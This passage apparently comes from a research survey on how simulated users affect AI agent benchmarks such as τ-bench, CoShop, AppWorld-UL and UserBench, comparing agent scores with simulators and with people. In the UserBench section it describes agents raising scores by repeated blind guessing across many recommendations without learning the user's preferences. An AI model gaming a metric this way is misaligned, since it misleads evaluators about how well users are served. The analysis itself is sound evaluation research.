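In these experiments the model eventually learns every requirement. Real users may never mention some of them, and Kim and colleagues measured how that affects a coding agent that can't ask questions. They rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to vary style and content separately. A casual rewrite that kept all the information made no significant difference for any of the four models they tested this way. When the requests were both casual and as sparse as real ones, success rates fell for all seven models in the main comparison, by 6.4 points on average.

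In bug reports, the description of what the software should do instead mattered far more than the rest. If a user writes only that a page crashes when a form is empty, the agent can stop the crash but has no way to determine whether the user wants an error message or a blank result. Leaving out this desired behaviour lowered scores by 8.0 points on average, while leaving out reproduction steps, technical environment and incidental details together lowered them by only 1.8. So much of the length of a complete bug report did little for the agents' scores. With the sparse requests, MiMo V2.5 Pro also rose from fourth place to second, although it finished only half a point ahead of Qwen3.7 Plus.

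An agent that can ask questions may recover what the user left out. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o shorten the 500 reports in SWE-bench Verified. They gave agents the full report, the short version alone, or the short version plus a simulated user who answered questions from the full report. Every model solved significantly more tasks when it could ask questions than with the short version alone, with gains of up to 74%. When they could ask, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-report score, but Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54%. Putting every detail in the first message would have hidden this difference, as the long opening did in the Lisbon example.

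However, the agents rarely asked the user questions until the researchers changed the prompt to require it, so the results measure how well the agents used answers more than whether they would have asked a real customer. The simulated user could also name the files that needed changing, which the original report might not have done. GPT-4o's short versions contained fewer code snippets and error messages than naturally vague reports, so the experiment probably removed more information than real users leave out.

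### A user who opens up only to some agents

If a simulator answers every question fully, an agent can do well by asking many questions. That may be acceptable for a flight booking, but people don't usually tell a stranger about a painful experience just because the stranger asks. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that reveals more only if the agent behaves well. The simulator comes from *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of agents that offer emotional companionship.

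Each simulated user has an inventory of things to say, sorted into facts, feelings and deep vulnerabilities. A hidden trust level from 0 to 4 determines how deep the user may go:

$$\text{permitted depth} = \begin{cases} \text{facts} & \text{if level} < 2 \\ \text{feelings} & \text{if } 2 \le \text{level} < 4 \\ \text{deep vulnerabilities} & \text{if level} = 4 \end{cases}$$

An accurate response to the user's feelings raises the level to at least 2. If the agent keeps responding this way, the level rises to 3, and it can reach 4 once the agent has handled a disclosed feeling without evading it or lecturing. A lecture or judgemental remark lowers the level by one, and a bland reply lowers it to 1 if it was higher. If a user at level 3 gets a lecture, the agent has to raise the level by two before she can mention what troubles her most, though she may still choose not to. An agent that only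 asks questions learns only facts, however many questions it asks.

Liu, He and colleagues tested 12 agents with 100 simulated users each. Repeating the test with a different random seed moved no agent by more than one place in the ranking. They then trained a version of the simulator without information about which item required which level of trust. This moved agents by up to three places, although none of their scores changed detectably. Replacing the trained simulator with a prompted GPT-5.1 raised every agent's score, by 0.521 points, but moved none by more than two places. A developer who compared these scores with older results would have mistaken the change of simulator for progress.

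The three-place shift is weaker evidence for the importance of gradual disclosure than it seems, because the simulator trained without the extra information still learned from example conversations to open up gradually. Both versions therefore disclosed information in much the same way. It is also unclear how well the levels describe real users. In 999 real conversations, users tended to mention deeper matters after the agent reached the corresponding level. But when the researchers had the user's and the agent's sides judged separately, the agent's progress through the levels no longer reliably predicted how much the user eventually disclosed.

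### Users who don't yet know what they want

All these simulators model a user who has an answer and is merely slow to give it. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that people often have no settled preference to disclose. Someone buying her first hiking boots can state her size and budget, but not how deep the tread should be if she has never heard that tread depth matters. She may form a preference after seeing two pairs or hearing an explanation. This also affects how to interpret the figure of 56% for first messages, because a researcher who reconstructs a goal from a finished conversation can't tell whether the user held a requirement back or only thought of it after seeing the first answer.

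Their model of such users, CoPref, distinguishes three kinds of product feature. The user can state some preferences when asked, recognises others only when she sees examples, and needs a technical explanation before she can form the rest. Which features fall into each group varies from person to person. In a study with 25 people who imagined buying a sweater, every participant asked for examples or an explanation for at least one of ten features. Participants then stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after reading an explanation. The study was small and counted any written preference, even one the participant might have changed when actually shopping.

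CoShop is a shopping benchmark built on this model, covering clothes, films and books. The agent talks to the simulated user for up to five turns, searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The user then picks one based on the preferences formed by that point, and the agent succeeds only if the pick is the target item. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when every preference was stated at the start, but only 27.6% of the time with CoPref users.

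Part of this drop would occur with any user who reveals preferences gradually. A comparison with GPT-5.2 separates that part from the effect of users needing help to answer. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0% of the time when users could answer any question, and 27.7% of the time when they needed examples or explanations for some features. The agents asked plenty of questions and showed examples, but hardly ever explained a technical feature. A simulator with a complete list of preferences would not have exposed this weakness, because its user can answer questions about technical features such as tread depth from the start.

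CoPref also simplifies how preferences form. A simulated user needs only one example or explanation to form a preference, and she never forgets or revises it. More importantly, each user has a target item, the last thing a real customer bought or rated highly, which determines what she will prefer once she learns about a feature. Her preferences are therefore fixed before the conversation starts, and she only becomes more aware of them. A real shopper might come to want different boots depending on which pair she saw first.

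### Why benchmarks keep fixed goals

Even in CoPref, the fixed target gives the benchmark an answer to check. If the user could end up wanting any of several pairs of boots, a judge would have to decide whether the agent had served her well, and that judge would make mistakes. The goal must be complete for the answer to be checkable, but the opening message can still be vague. Tack and colleagues revealed the goal over several turns and scored the result against the original answer. CoShop's simulator writes each message using only the preferences the user has formed so far.

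Some real requests are also long. The GitHub reports in *SWE-bench* (2023) average 195 words, and the longest has 4,477. The people who wrote them had good reason to be thorough, because strangers might read the reports weeks later. A developer may also paste a whole specification into the first message to an agent. Users may still send more messages after a long opening. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) collected real projects such as apps and games, and the median user wrote 7 messages in the shorter set and 26 in the longer one.

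A benchmark in which every user was terse would therefore also be unrealistic. Kim and colleagues based the mix of information in their test on the real requests. About three quarters of their tasks contain only a problem statement and the rest add incidental details, which brings the average length to 1,417 characters, almost the same as in real use. The mix still omits the 12% of real requests that contain more information.

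## Do agents score differently with simulated users than with people?

Agents usually score higher with simulated users, at least on τ-bench, which researchers have run in full with people. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose language models that played the customer, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. Nothing else in the test changed, so the 14-point gap comes from the change of user. The human figure could be off by about four points in either direction by chance, and 77.8% is the highest of many results, so the typical gap is smaller.

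### How much depends on the choice of simulator?

Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. They ran all 115 shop tasks three times with each simulator. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Replacing the older Claude model with the newer one raised the agent's score by almost nine points. The newer model may play the customer more competently, and it may also have seen the benchmark's tasks in training.

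The comparison with people used 18 of these tasks, chosen by difficulty. The researchers ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both the agent and the simulated user, then picked three tasks for each possible number of successes from zero to five. The agent's success rate with simulated users on the 18 tasks is therefore 50% by design. With participants from the United States, it was 45.2%. This difference of about five points is weak evidence about the benchmark as a whole, because the selection has a far larger share of hard tasks than the full set. At particular levels of difficulty, the differences were much larger.

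### Errors that cancel in the average

Both studies measure these hidden differences with the expected calibration error. They sort the tasks into groups by difficulty and compare the agent's success rates with people and with simulated users in each group:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_i w_i \,\bigl|\,s_i^{\text{people}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}}\,\bigr|$$

Here $s_i$ is the success rate in group i, and $w_i$ is that group's share of the tasks or conversations. Because the formula drops the sign of each difference, an overestimate in one group can't make up for an underestimate in another. An invented example with 100 tasks shows the effect:

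| Difficulty | Tasks | Success with simulated users | Success with people | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 40 | 20% | 40% | −20 |
| Moderate | 40 | 70% | 50% | +20 |
| Easy | 20 | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| All tasks | 100 | 54% | 54% | 0 |

The averages are equal, but the calibration error is 0.4 × 20 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.2 × 0 = 16 points. A developer who looked only at the averages would trust the simulator, then spend time on hard tasks that already go fairly well with people and neglect the moderate ones that don't.

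The American participants in the shop study produced a similar pattern, with a calibration error of 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs. It succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in three of five simulated runs (60%).

The result for the hardest tasks needs some caution, because Seshadri and colleagues defined the difficulty levels by the same simulated runs that they then compared with people. An agent that solves a task 30% of the time still has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of failing it five times in a row. The agent was probably unlucky on some of the tasks labelled 0%, and would have done better on them in new simulated runs too. Bad luck doesn't explain the result for the 60% tasks. GPT-4o averaged 67.8% over all shop tasks, so new simulated runs would be more likely to raise the scores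 on these tasks a little than to lower them to 39%. But each level has only three tasks, and a single badly worded goal could account for much of the gap.

Zhou and colleagues largely avoided this problem by defining a task's difficulty as the agent's average success across all their simulators. They also measured the calibration error between batches of people, which was 8.1 points. Random variation keeps this error above zero because the measure sums absolute differences. GPT-4o's error was 9.6 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 8.1, so the best simulators predicted the agent's success about as well as another group of people did. GPT-5.1's error was 17.2 points and GPT-3.5 Turbo's was 33.9.

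### One simulated customer for many kinds of speaker

The average for American participants in the shop study combines two different results. With White speakers of Standard American English, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time, almost exactly the 50% measured with simulated users. The calibration error was still 11.7 points, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out in the overall success rate. With Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, the agent succeeded 39.4% of the time, and the calibration error was 20.3 points.

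The gap between speakers of Standard American English and speakers of African American Vernacular English grew with age. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the agent succeeded 49.2% of the time with the first group and 41.0% with the second. Among those aged 55 or over, it succeeded 52.1% and 33.4% of the time, although the 33.4% comes from only 22 people. Across all ages, the gap remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The agent's success rates with the young participants from India, Kenya and Nigeria were 46.2%, 43.5% and 43.7%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

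The cause of the gap between the American groups is unclear. Both groups wrote about 12.5 words per turn and used politeness markers in 19% to 20% of their turns, so length and politeness can't explain it. The agent took the right kind of action with the wrong details, such as exchanging the correct item for the wrong version, in 39.0% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English and 25.2% of those with the other group. Grammar or vocabulary may have misled the agent, but the recruitment tied dialect to race, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. A benchmark with one standard simulated customer produces a single score for all these people, so it can't show that the agent serves some of them worse.

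### Do the scores reflect what users thought of the agent?

All these success rates come from τ-bench's automatic reward, which checks the database and a few required phrases. In Zhou and colleagues' study, participants also said whether the agent had completed their task. They judged the outcome a success in 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those with a reward of 1. Their ratings of efficiency, effort and overall quality were nearly the same whether the reward was 0 or 1.

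When participants and the reward disagree, either may be wrong. A participant can't see the database, so she may leave happy even though the agent sent the refund to the wrong card. In other cases the reward is too strict or too crude. A real customer in Mei Davis's place might forgive the missing amount, but the agent loses its whole reward for it. An agent can also earn full marks for refusing a request that the shop's policy forbids. When participants reported that policy had blocked their request and that the agent had explained this clearly, the reward was 1 in 81% of cases. The 63.6% therefore measures correct outcomes under the benchmark's rules, and the share of satisfied customers may be higher or lower.

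Having a language model rate the agent in the user's place introduces a different error. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 fill in the questionnaire for the same conversations the human participants had rated. The model's average rating was 1.11 points higher than the participants' on a three-point scale for how human the agent seemed, and 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale for whether the user would want to use the agent again. But its ratings of whether the agent had completed the task were slightly lower than the participants'. A developer who relied on the model's ratings would conclude that users liked the agent much more than they did.

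### Customers who are free to say no

The participants in both studies had to pursue the goal on their screen, whereas real customers can lose interest. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used real conversations between an AI sales agent for a Chinese matchmaking service and 2,790 parents seeking partners for their adult children. Of these parents, 793 eventually paid.

The simulator received a real conversation up to a certain point and a profile of the parent, then wrote the parent's next message. Another language model rated the real and simulated messages on a scale from 0 to 4 (resisting, exploring, engaging, considering, deciding). Chen defines depth bias as the simulated message's rating minus the real one's, so a positive value means the simulated parent seems closer to buying than the real one was.

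Over 374 conversations, the average bias was 0.09 steps for parents who later paid and 0.40 steps for those who didn't. Among the parents who didn't pay, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Only 21.9% of the real messages seemed to show a parent considering a purchase, compared with 40.1% of the simulated ones. At one point a real parent wrote "Busy", while the simulated parent asked "How much?"

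Chen then changed the prompt to tell the simulator that it could be uninterested, impatient or evasive. The bias for non-buyers fell to 0.10, but the bias for buyers changed to −0.19, so the difference between the groups stayed at about 0.3. Chen concludes that the simulator had learned to act uninterested, but not which parents should act that way.

Even an excellent simulator would show some of this difference, because it has only the conversation so far and a short profile, while the real parent's reply also depends on thoughts she hasn't expressed. Suppose 100 parents have said the same things up to this point, and half of them will buy. A simulator that reproduces the full mix of their replies will on average seem too keen for the half who don't buy and too reluctant for the half who do. The bias across both groups is a fairer test. With the ordinary prompt it was 0.24, so those simulated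 parents were too keen overall. The new prompt added a sentence or two of instruction and corrected most of that, bringing the bias to −0.04.

The simulated parents also responded more favorably to sales pitches than real parents did. After a pitch, real parents seemed to be considering a purchase 45.3% of the time, and simulated parents 75.2%. An agent trained with such a simulator could learn to pitch far more often than works with real customers. Chen didn't test this, since the study covers single messages rather than whole conversations and doesn't score any agents. The language model's labels also haven't been checked by people.

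### Does a stable score show that the simulator is accurate?

A benchmark's scores may also change little when its designers switch simulators. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) contains 516 tasks set in imitations of nine everyday apps. In one task, the user wants to forward an announcement to an email address that doesn't exist, and only the simulator has the correct address. The simulator has a fixed list of questions and answers. If the agent asks about something on the list, it rephrases the stored answer. Otherwise it deflects, for instance by telling the agent to decide.

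An agent passes a task if it produces the right result and has asked for everything on the list. GPT-5.5 passed 39.2% of the tasks with GPT-4.1 as the user, 41.8% with another copy of GPT-5.5 and 44.5% with GPT-5. The standard deviation of these three scores is 2.2 points, compared with 3.5 for the four simulators in the shop study, so the AppWorld-UL scores are somewhat more stable. But all three AppWorld-UL simulators are OpenAI models, whereas the shop study used models from three companies.

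Fixed answers should make scores more stable. The simulated user doesn't choose which facts to volunteer or when to end the conversation, so the model that words its replies makes little difference. But every version of the simulator shares the designers' assumptions about users. For example, the simulated user always knows the answer to a question on the list and gives it immediately. If many real users replied "not sure, what do you think?", an agent might pass only 30% of the tasks with them, while all three simulators would still produce scores of about 42%.

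Chen, Trivedi and colleagues read 312 of the simulator's replies and judged only four to be wrong, based on whether a person with the same knowledge would respond similarly. This is good evidence that the simulator follows its list. But nobody ran the tasks with people as users, so we don't know whether the agents would score similarly with them. Agreement between simulators is only weak evidence that they would, since simulators often behave more like one another than like people.

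### Are simulated users simply too easy?

Zhou and colleagues call their simulated customers an "easy mode" for agents. They say agents score higher because these customers give information early, cooperate even when the agent makes mistakes and never become frustrated. This explanation fits the higher scores with most simulators, and it fits simulated customers' tendency to keep considering a purchase when real ones would leave. It fits several other results less well.

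Simulators with a more human style don't predict agents' success with people any better: across the 31 simulators, the correlation between communication style score and calibration error is almost exactly zero. This is evidence against the idea that unrealistic wording makes the test easier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tied with the human batches for the lowest calibration error, although its style score was only 26.4 out of 100. GPT-5.1 reacted to errors most like people did, but its calibration error was more than twice Claude's. The style scores compare averages, so they could miss a rare kind of message that causes many failures.

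The four simulators fine-tuned to imitate users or sound human also don't fit, because the agent did worse with them than with people. Zhou and colleagues say this happened because the models had trouble following a complicated role. That seems plausible, since UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. But it also means that an agent's score can fall because the simulator plays the user badly.

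People make such mistakes too. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with human participants and 45 with simulated users. In the conversations with people, they blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures and the agent alone for 24.5%. With simulated users, the figures were 40.0% and 48.9%. A participant who misreads the instructions and asks for the wrong keyboard lowers the agent's score, but a real customer is less likely to be mistaken about which keyboard she wants. Part of the difference in scores between people and simulators may therefore come from participants' careless role-play, and the difference could shrink with real customers.

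Making a simulated user less cooperative doesn't reliably bring agents' scores closer to their scores with people. Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for real users, and the simulator gave less of its information at the start. But the calibration error grew from 18 to 29 points. The prompt changed many behaviours at once and made the simulated users hedge too much, so it isn't clear which change increased the error.

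### Wording without the rest

Only a few experiments change a user's wording and leave most other behaviour alone. Seshadri and colleagues told GPT-4o to use polite words at most once or twice in a conversation. The agent's success rate on 18 tasks fell from 50.0% to 46.7%. With five runs per task, that is 42 successes in 90 conversations instead of 45, a difference that could easily be chance. In another test, they gave the simulated customer a typical name and a home city from India, Kenya or Nigeria. Success rates varied by a few points (55.6%, 51.1% and 47.8% respectively), although the customers' language showed no obvious differences.

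The calibration error did change with the less polite customers, falling by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and rising by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. But the researchers re-sorted the tasks by difficulty after the new runs, which moved 11 of the 18 to a different level, so these changes partly reflect the new grouping.

Shim and colleagues tested several kinds of difficult user separately. Some of their simulated users send very brief messages or ones cut off in the middle, such as "I want to res". Others grow angry after delays, ask for services that don't exist or chat about unrelated topics. A second program tracks what the user has said and makes sure every necessary fact eventually reaches the agent. The table shows the average success of five agents on τ-bench and on MultiWOZ, a set of tasks about booking restaurants, hotels,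 taxis and trains.

| Simulated user | MultiWOZ (%) | τ-bench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 61.0 | 29.7 |
| Brief or cut-off messages | 49.5 | 27.8 |
| Impatient | 55.1 | 26.8 |
| Asks for unavailable services | 54.1 | 26.7 |
| Goes off topic | 46.6 | 22.7 |

Brief and cut-off messages made little difference on τ-bench but lowered success by more than 11 points on MultiWOZ. Shim and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the tools. Agents on τ-bench have full instructions for every tool from the start, while those on MultiWOZ must look them up. After a fragmentary message, the MultiWOZ agents more often invented settings that the tools don't have. Users' anger did less harm than their chatting, but some agents apologised to impatient users so often that they ran out of their 30 permitted steps.

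Even the row for brief messages doesn't fully isolate wording, because a cut-off message also delays information. The casual rewrite of coding tasks best isolates wording, and it made no significant difference, but those agents received only one message. None of these experiments compares people and simulated users who differ only in wording or only in cooperation. The results suggest that the timing of information and the user's decisions often matter more than politeness or formality, but they don't show how much each contributes to the 14-point gap on τ-bench.

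### Scores and rankings

An inflated score does less harm if a developer only wants to know which of two agents is better. If a simulator adds ten points to every agent's score, the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change if the simulator helps some agents more than others, as the long opening message in the Lisbon example helped the agent that never asked questions. The human conversations on τ-bench can't show whether this happens, because each study tested only one agent with people.

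In experiments by Shim and colleagues, the five agents ranked in the same order with every type of difficult user on both benchmarks. Their scores were already far apart, from 12.0% to 45.5% on τ-bench, so losing a few points was unlikely to change their order. But some agents lost much more than others. With brief and cut-off messages on MultiWOZ, GPT-4.1-mini lost 4.5 points and Qwen3-30B lost 22.2, a difference that would decide the ranking between two agents of similar strength. All the users were simulated, so the results don't show how the agents would rank with real users.

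Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared rankings from simulated users with one based on real users. Six simulators took the user's part in 351 real projects, working with nine agents. A language model labelled each reaction, for example as accepting or rejecting the work, and the researchers ranked the agents by these labels. They ranked the same agents by the reactions of real users in about 1,000 other sessions per agent, then compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ:

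$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

C is the number of pairs of agents that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Nine agents make 36 pairs. The best simulator reached 0.67, or 30 pairs in the same order and 6 reversed. A simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 reached only 0.44, or 26 pairs in the same order and 10 reversed, although it resembled the real users more closely. It scored 87 out of 100 for matching their behaviour as a group and 83 for preserving each person's goal, requirements and manner, compared with 79 and 74 for the simulator that reached 0.67.

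With only nine agents, the difference between these two simulators amounts to four pairs. The real users also worked on different projects from the simulated ones, which could account for some of the reversed pairs. But *SimEval-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026), a study of search systems, also found that human-like behaviour is a poor guide to accurate rankings. Across 48 cases, the correlation between how well simulators passed as human and how well they ranked the systems was only 0.09. A narrower measure, how closely the simulators matched the depth at which real users clicked in the results, was more strongly related to the rankings, with a correlation of 0.43 in absolute value.

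The simulator with the best ranking in the comparison of nine agents came from *SimulatorArena* (2025), which is more favourable to simulated users. It concludes that they can be an effective, cheap substitute for people who talk to AI assistants and rate them. The study covered mathematics tutoring and writing, where the assistant's main product is text that the user can read and judge. Agents that create files or change records are harder to judge from the conversation alone.

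In one of the projects used by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, the user wanted a name, logo, description and banner for a YouTube channel. The image generator failed for two agents. One drew the logo and banner with code and delivered both as image files. The other delivered no images, only prompts for the user to paste into a different image generator. The simulated user called both packages "perfect".

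## How does UserBench measure alignment with a user's preferences?

UserBench gives an agent a trip to plan and scores its bookings by how well they fit the traveller's preferences. GPT-4o plays the traveller and hints at each preference instead of stating it. Qian and colleagues wrote strict rules for what the traveller reveals and when. These rules help make comparisons between agents fair, but they also account for part of the benchmark's low figures.

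### A traveller who only hints

UserBench imitates three traits of how people make requests: underspecification, incrementality and indirectness. People make a request before they have worked out the whole goal, so UserBench opens with only the basic details of the trip. The rest of the goal emerges during the conversation, so UserBench reveals one preference at a time. People may also obscure or soften what they want, for social or strategic reasons, so UserBench words each preference as a hint.

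The preferences come from a catalogue of 82, covering flights, hotels, apartments, rental cars and restaurants. Each has several implicit expressions, which are remarks that should let the agent infer the preference. There are 902 expressions, an average of 11 per preference. For example, a traveller who wants a direct flight might mention a packed schedule and ask for "travel routes that minimize transit time". Qian and colleagues write that they validated the expressions but don't describe how.

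Each test trip, or scenario, combines preferences at random, and the digits in its name show how many preferences each part of the trip has. Travel-223 has three parts, such as a flight, a hotel and a car. Two of them have two preferences each, and the other has three. The agent must satisfy these target preferences without seeing them. The easiest scenarios have two preferences per part, and the hardest have up to four.

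The text of the paper gives 417 test scenarios, but its statistics table gives 471. The larger number is probably right, because it is the sum of the table's counts for the three difficulty levels and the same team used it again in later work.

### Three right answers among eighteen

The agent has 20 turns. In each turn it can write to the traveller, search a database or recommend an option. A search succeeds only if it includes all the right details, such as the city and the dates, and UserBench deliberately makes every fifth search fail.

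For each part of the trip, the database holds 18 options, which GPT-4o generated under human supervision. Three satisfy every target preference, and the cheapest of these counts as the best. Ten violate at least one preference. The other five are noise, such as a flight that takes 1,000 hours and costs a million dollars. Prices include extras, so a $350 flight with a $150 upgrade costs $500 for a traveller who wants business class. The traveller's first message asks for the cheapest option that fits her preferences, so the agent doesn't have to ask about money.

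The best option earns 1.0, the other two correct ones earn 0.8, and everything else earns 0. If a trip has n parts and $O_i$ is the set of options that the agent recommended for part i, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{o\in O_i} r(o)$$

where r(o) is the value of option o. In the main test, the agent may recommend only one option per part. In a second version it may recommend several, and the highest value counts. An agent that finds the best hotel and a correct but dearer flight gets (1.0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9. A hotel that meets three of four preferences earns nothing.

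Qian and colleagues don't report a score for random guessing, which would be a useful baseline. An agent that rules out the noise options and picks at random from the other 13 would average (1.0 + 2 × 0.8)/13 = 0.20 and choose a correct option 3/13 (23%) of the time.

### What the traveller will and won't answer

Whenever the agent writes to the traveller, GPT-4o first sorts the message into one of four types. The type determines the reply:

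- After a specific question about a target preference, the traveller hints at that preference.
- After a specific question about something else, a fixed reply tells the agent that she has no preference there, or has perhaps mentioned it already.
- After a general question about preferences, a fixed reply complains that the question is "too vague and general" and asks for a more concrete one.
- After any other message, she gives a short, half-hearted answer that reveals nothing.

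If three turns in a row pass without a successful question, the traveller volunteers a random preference, again as a hint. Qian and colleagues count this as passive elicitation, and a preference revealed by a successful question as active elicitation.

The simulated user reveals at most one preference per message from the agent, however many questions that message contains. In one of UserBench's sample conversations, Claude 4 Sonnet asked about connecting flights, airlines, amenities and checked bags in a single message. A person could have answered all four questions in one reply, but the simulated traveller said only that she didn't mind a connection if she got to see another airport. When the agent repeated the other three questions together, she complained that it was being too vague. It then asked about bags alone and learned that she had no preference. She mentioned that United always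 looks after her well only after the agent asked about airlines alone.

The question about airlines was much the same all three times, so the outcome depended on the rest of the message and on how GPT-4o sorted it. GPT-4o doesn't sort messages consistently. In another sample conversation, Qwen3-32B listed topics for the hotel, the car and the restaurant and got the complaint. It then sent an even longer list on the same three subjects, and this time the traveller hinted that she wanted parking at the hotel.

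The limit of one preference per message also uses up turns. A Travel-444 scenario has 12 target preferences, so an agent that uncovers them all by asking needs 12 successful questions. Adding three searches and three recommendations brings the total to 18 of its 20 turns, which leaves only two for attempts that fail.

### Results from 2025

Qian and colleagues tested 11 models as agents. They report in the abstract that answers matched all of the user's wishes only 20% of the time on average, and that even the most advanced models uncovered fewer than 30% of the preferences by asking. The table shows six of the models. "Revealed" is the share of target preferences that came up during the conversation, whether the agent asked about them or the traveller volunteered them.

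| Agent | Score, one choice | Revealed | Score, several choices | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.329 | 27.3% | 0.710 | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.317 | 29.7% | 0.673 | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.307 | 34.3% | 0.612 | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.210 | 31.8% | 0.391 | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.180 | 28.9% | 0.182 | 20.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 14.0% | 0.311 | 15.3% |

The 20% seems to refer to single bookings, not whole trips. In the single-choice test, the 11 models found a correct option for 22% of the parts on average, about the rate of a blind guess among the plausible options. Eight scored 0.21 or less, and only GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet did clearly better than guessing.

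But the weaker agents weren't guessing at random. In a further test with four models, Qian and colleagues removed five of the ten wrong options, which raises the score of a random guess from 0.20 to 0.33. GPT-4o's score rose only from 0.340 to 0.360 and Qwen3-32B's from 0.210 to 0.241, while Qwen3-14B's fell slightly. Something biased these agents towards wrong options or kept them from recommending anything. They may have picked cheap options that violated a preference because the traveller asks for low prices, but nobody has tested this.

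### High scores with few questions

Scores were about 40% lower when agents could make only one recommendation than when they could make several. An agent can score higher while learning less about the traveller. When GPT-4o could make several recommendations, its score more than doubled, but the share of the traveller's preferences it uncovered fell from 27% to 15%. Under the same condition, Claude 4 Sonnet uncovered almost three times as many preferences as GPT-4o but scored about 0.1 lower.

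Repeated guessing explains how this is possible. On a Travel-22 trip, two searches leave 18 turns, enough for nine recommendations per part. Nine different blind picks from 13 plausible options include a correct one with probability

$$1 - \binom{10}{9}\Big/\binom{13}{9} = 1 - \frac{10}{715} \approx 0.99$$

An agent could therefore score at least 0.8 on nearly every part of such a trip without asking the traveller anything. Qian and colleagues also attribute the higher scores to guessing and brute force. When an agent can give several choices, the score measures user alignment only in the sense that something on a long list would suit the traveller.

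The total share of preferences revealed can also mislead, because it can rise when an agent asks worse questions. In the single-choice test, GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B had similar totals, 27.3% and 28.9%. Most of GPT-4o's total came from its questions (24.1 points, with 3.3 volunteered), whereas most of Qwen3-8B's came from the traveller volunteering preferences after a run of unproductive turns (17.7 points, with 11.2 from questions). Active elicitation, which counts only the preferences revealed by asking, is therefore more informative than the total.

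An agent that knows a lot about a user's preferences may still choose badly. Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest active elicitation in both versions but ranked third by score in both. To choose correctly, an agent has to interpret each hint, remember it and check it against a long list of options.

### "Do you have any preferences for the car?"

GPT-4o's sorting instructions use this question as the example of one that is too vague, and "What exact model of the car do you like?" as the example of a good one. But the vague example is a normal way to start in ordinary life, and many people who rent a car would have no answer to the question about the exact model.

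Suppose a traveller wants a rental car with an automatic transmission, room for five, unlimited mileage and airport pick-up. The agent asks a general question, then asks whether she needs unlimited mileage. In UserBench, the simulated user answers the first message with a fixed complaint and the second with a hint, perhaps that she plans to drive a lot. The agent has uncovered one of her four preferences (25%), and one of its two messages (50%) counts as valid.

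A real customer might reply to the first question with "automatic, theres 5 of us". After the same two questions, the agent would know three of the four preferences, or 75%. Another customer might write "not really, just cheap", which tells the agent nothing new, so the figure would stay at 25%. If half of customers answered each way, the average would be 50%, twice the UserBench figure, even though the agent behaved the same way.

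These numbers are invented, and the true effect could be smaller. Hardly any customer would call the question too vague and then wait for a better one, although some people can't describe what they want until they see examples, as in the sweater study by Saracay and colleagues. Real users also tend to include more of their goal in the first message, as Gul and colleagues found, whereas the UserBench traveller gives only the basic details and her limited budget. Other simulators state the goal up front, but this one withholds more than many people would.

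### What the figures say about the agents

Some of the failures would matter with any user. In one sample conversation, DeepSeek-V3 had to find an apartment and a rental car in Austin. It asked how many people were travelling, got no clear answer and recommended an apartment that didn't fit. It then searched for cars and recommended one without asking any questions about it, which was also wrong. A more forthcoming user might have helped with the apartment, but would have had little reason to talk about the car because the agent never mentioned it.

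The agents' instructions also tell them to ask clear, specific questions, avoid general ones and expect indirect answers. An agent that keeps asking broad questions after the complaint is therefore failing to follow instructions, even if the same questions would work well with a real person. The limit of 20 turns doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, since agents didn't consistently improve when they had more turns. Their longer conversations often became repetitive or drifted off topic.

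Other figures depend heavily on the simulator. Only 27.8% of GPT-4o's questions counted as valid, and Qian and colleagues describe the invalid ones as vague or off-topic. But a specific question also counts as invalid if the simulated traveller has no preference on the subject, as with Claude's question about bags. An agent can't know in advance which subjects the traveller has preferences about, so part of the low rate is due to chance.

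It is also unclear why trips become harder as the number of preferences per part increases. Qian and colleagues suggest that many preferences about one hotel overload the agent's reasoning. Guessing doesn't become harder, because every part still has three correct options among 18. But an agent needs four successful questions to uncover four preferences and only two to uncover two, which alone could lower the score. Giving the agent all the preferences at the start, as Saracay and colleagues did in their shopping benchmark, would help separate the two explanations. If the scores then stayed low, the cause would be reasoning. Qian and colleagues don't report such a test.

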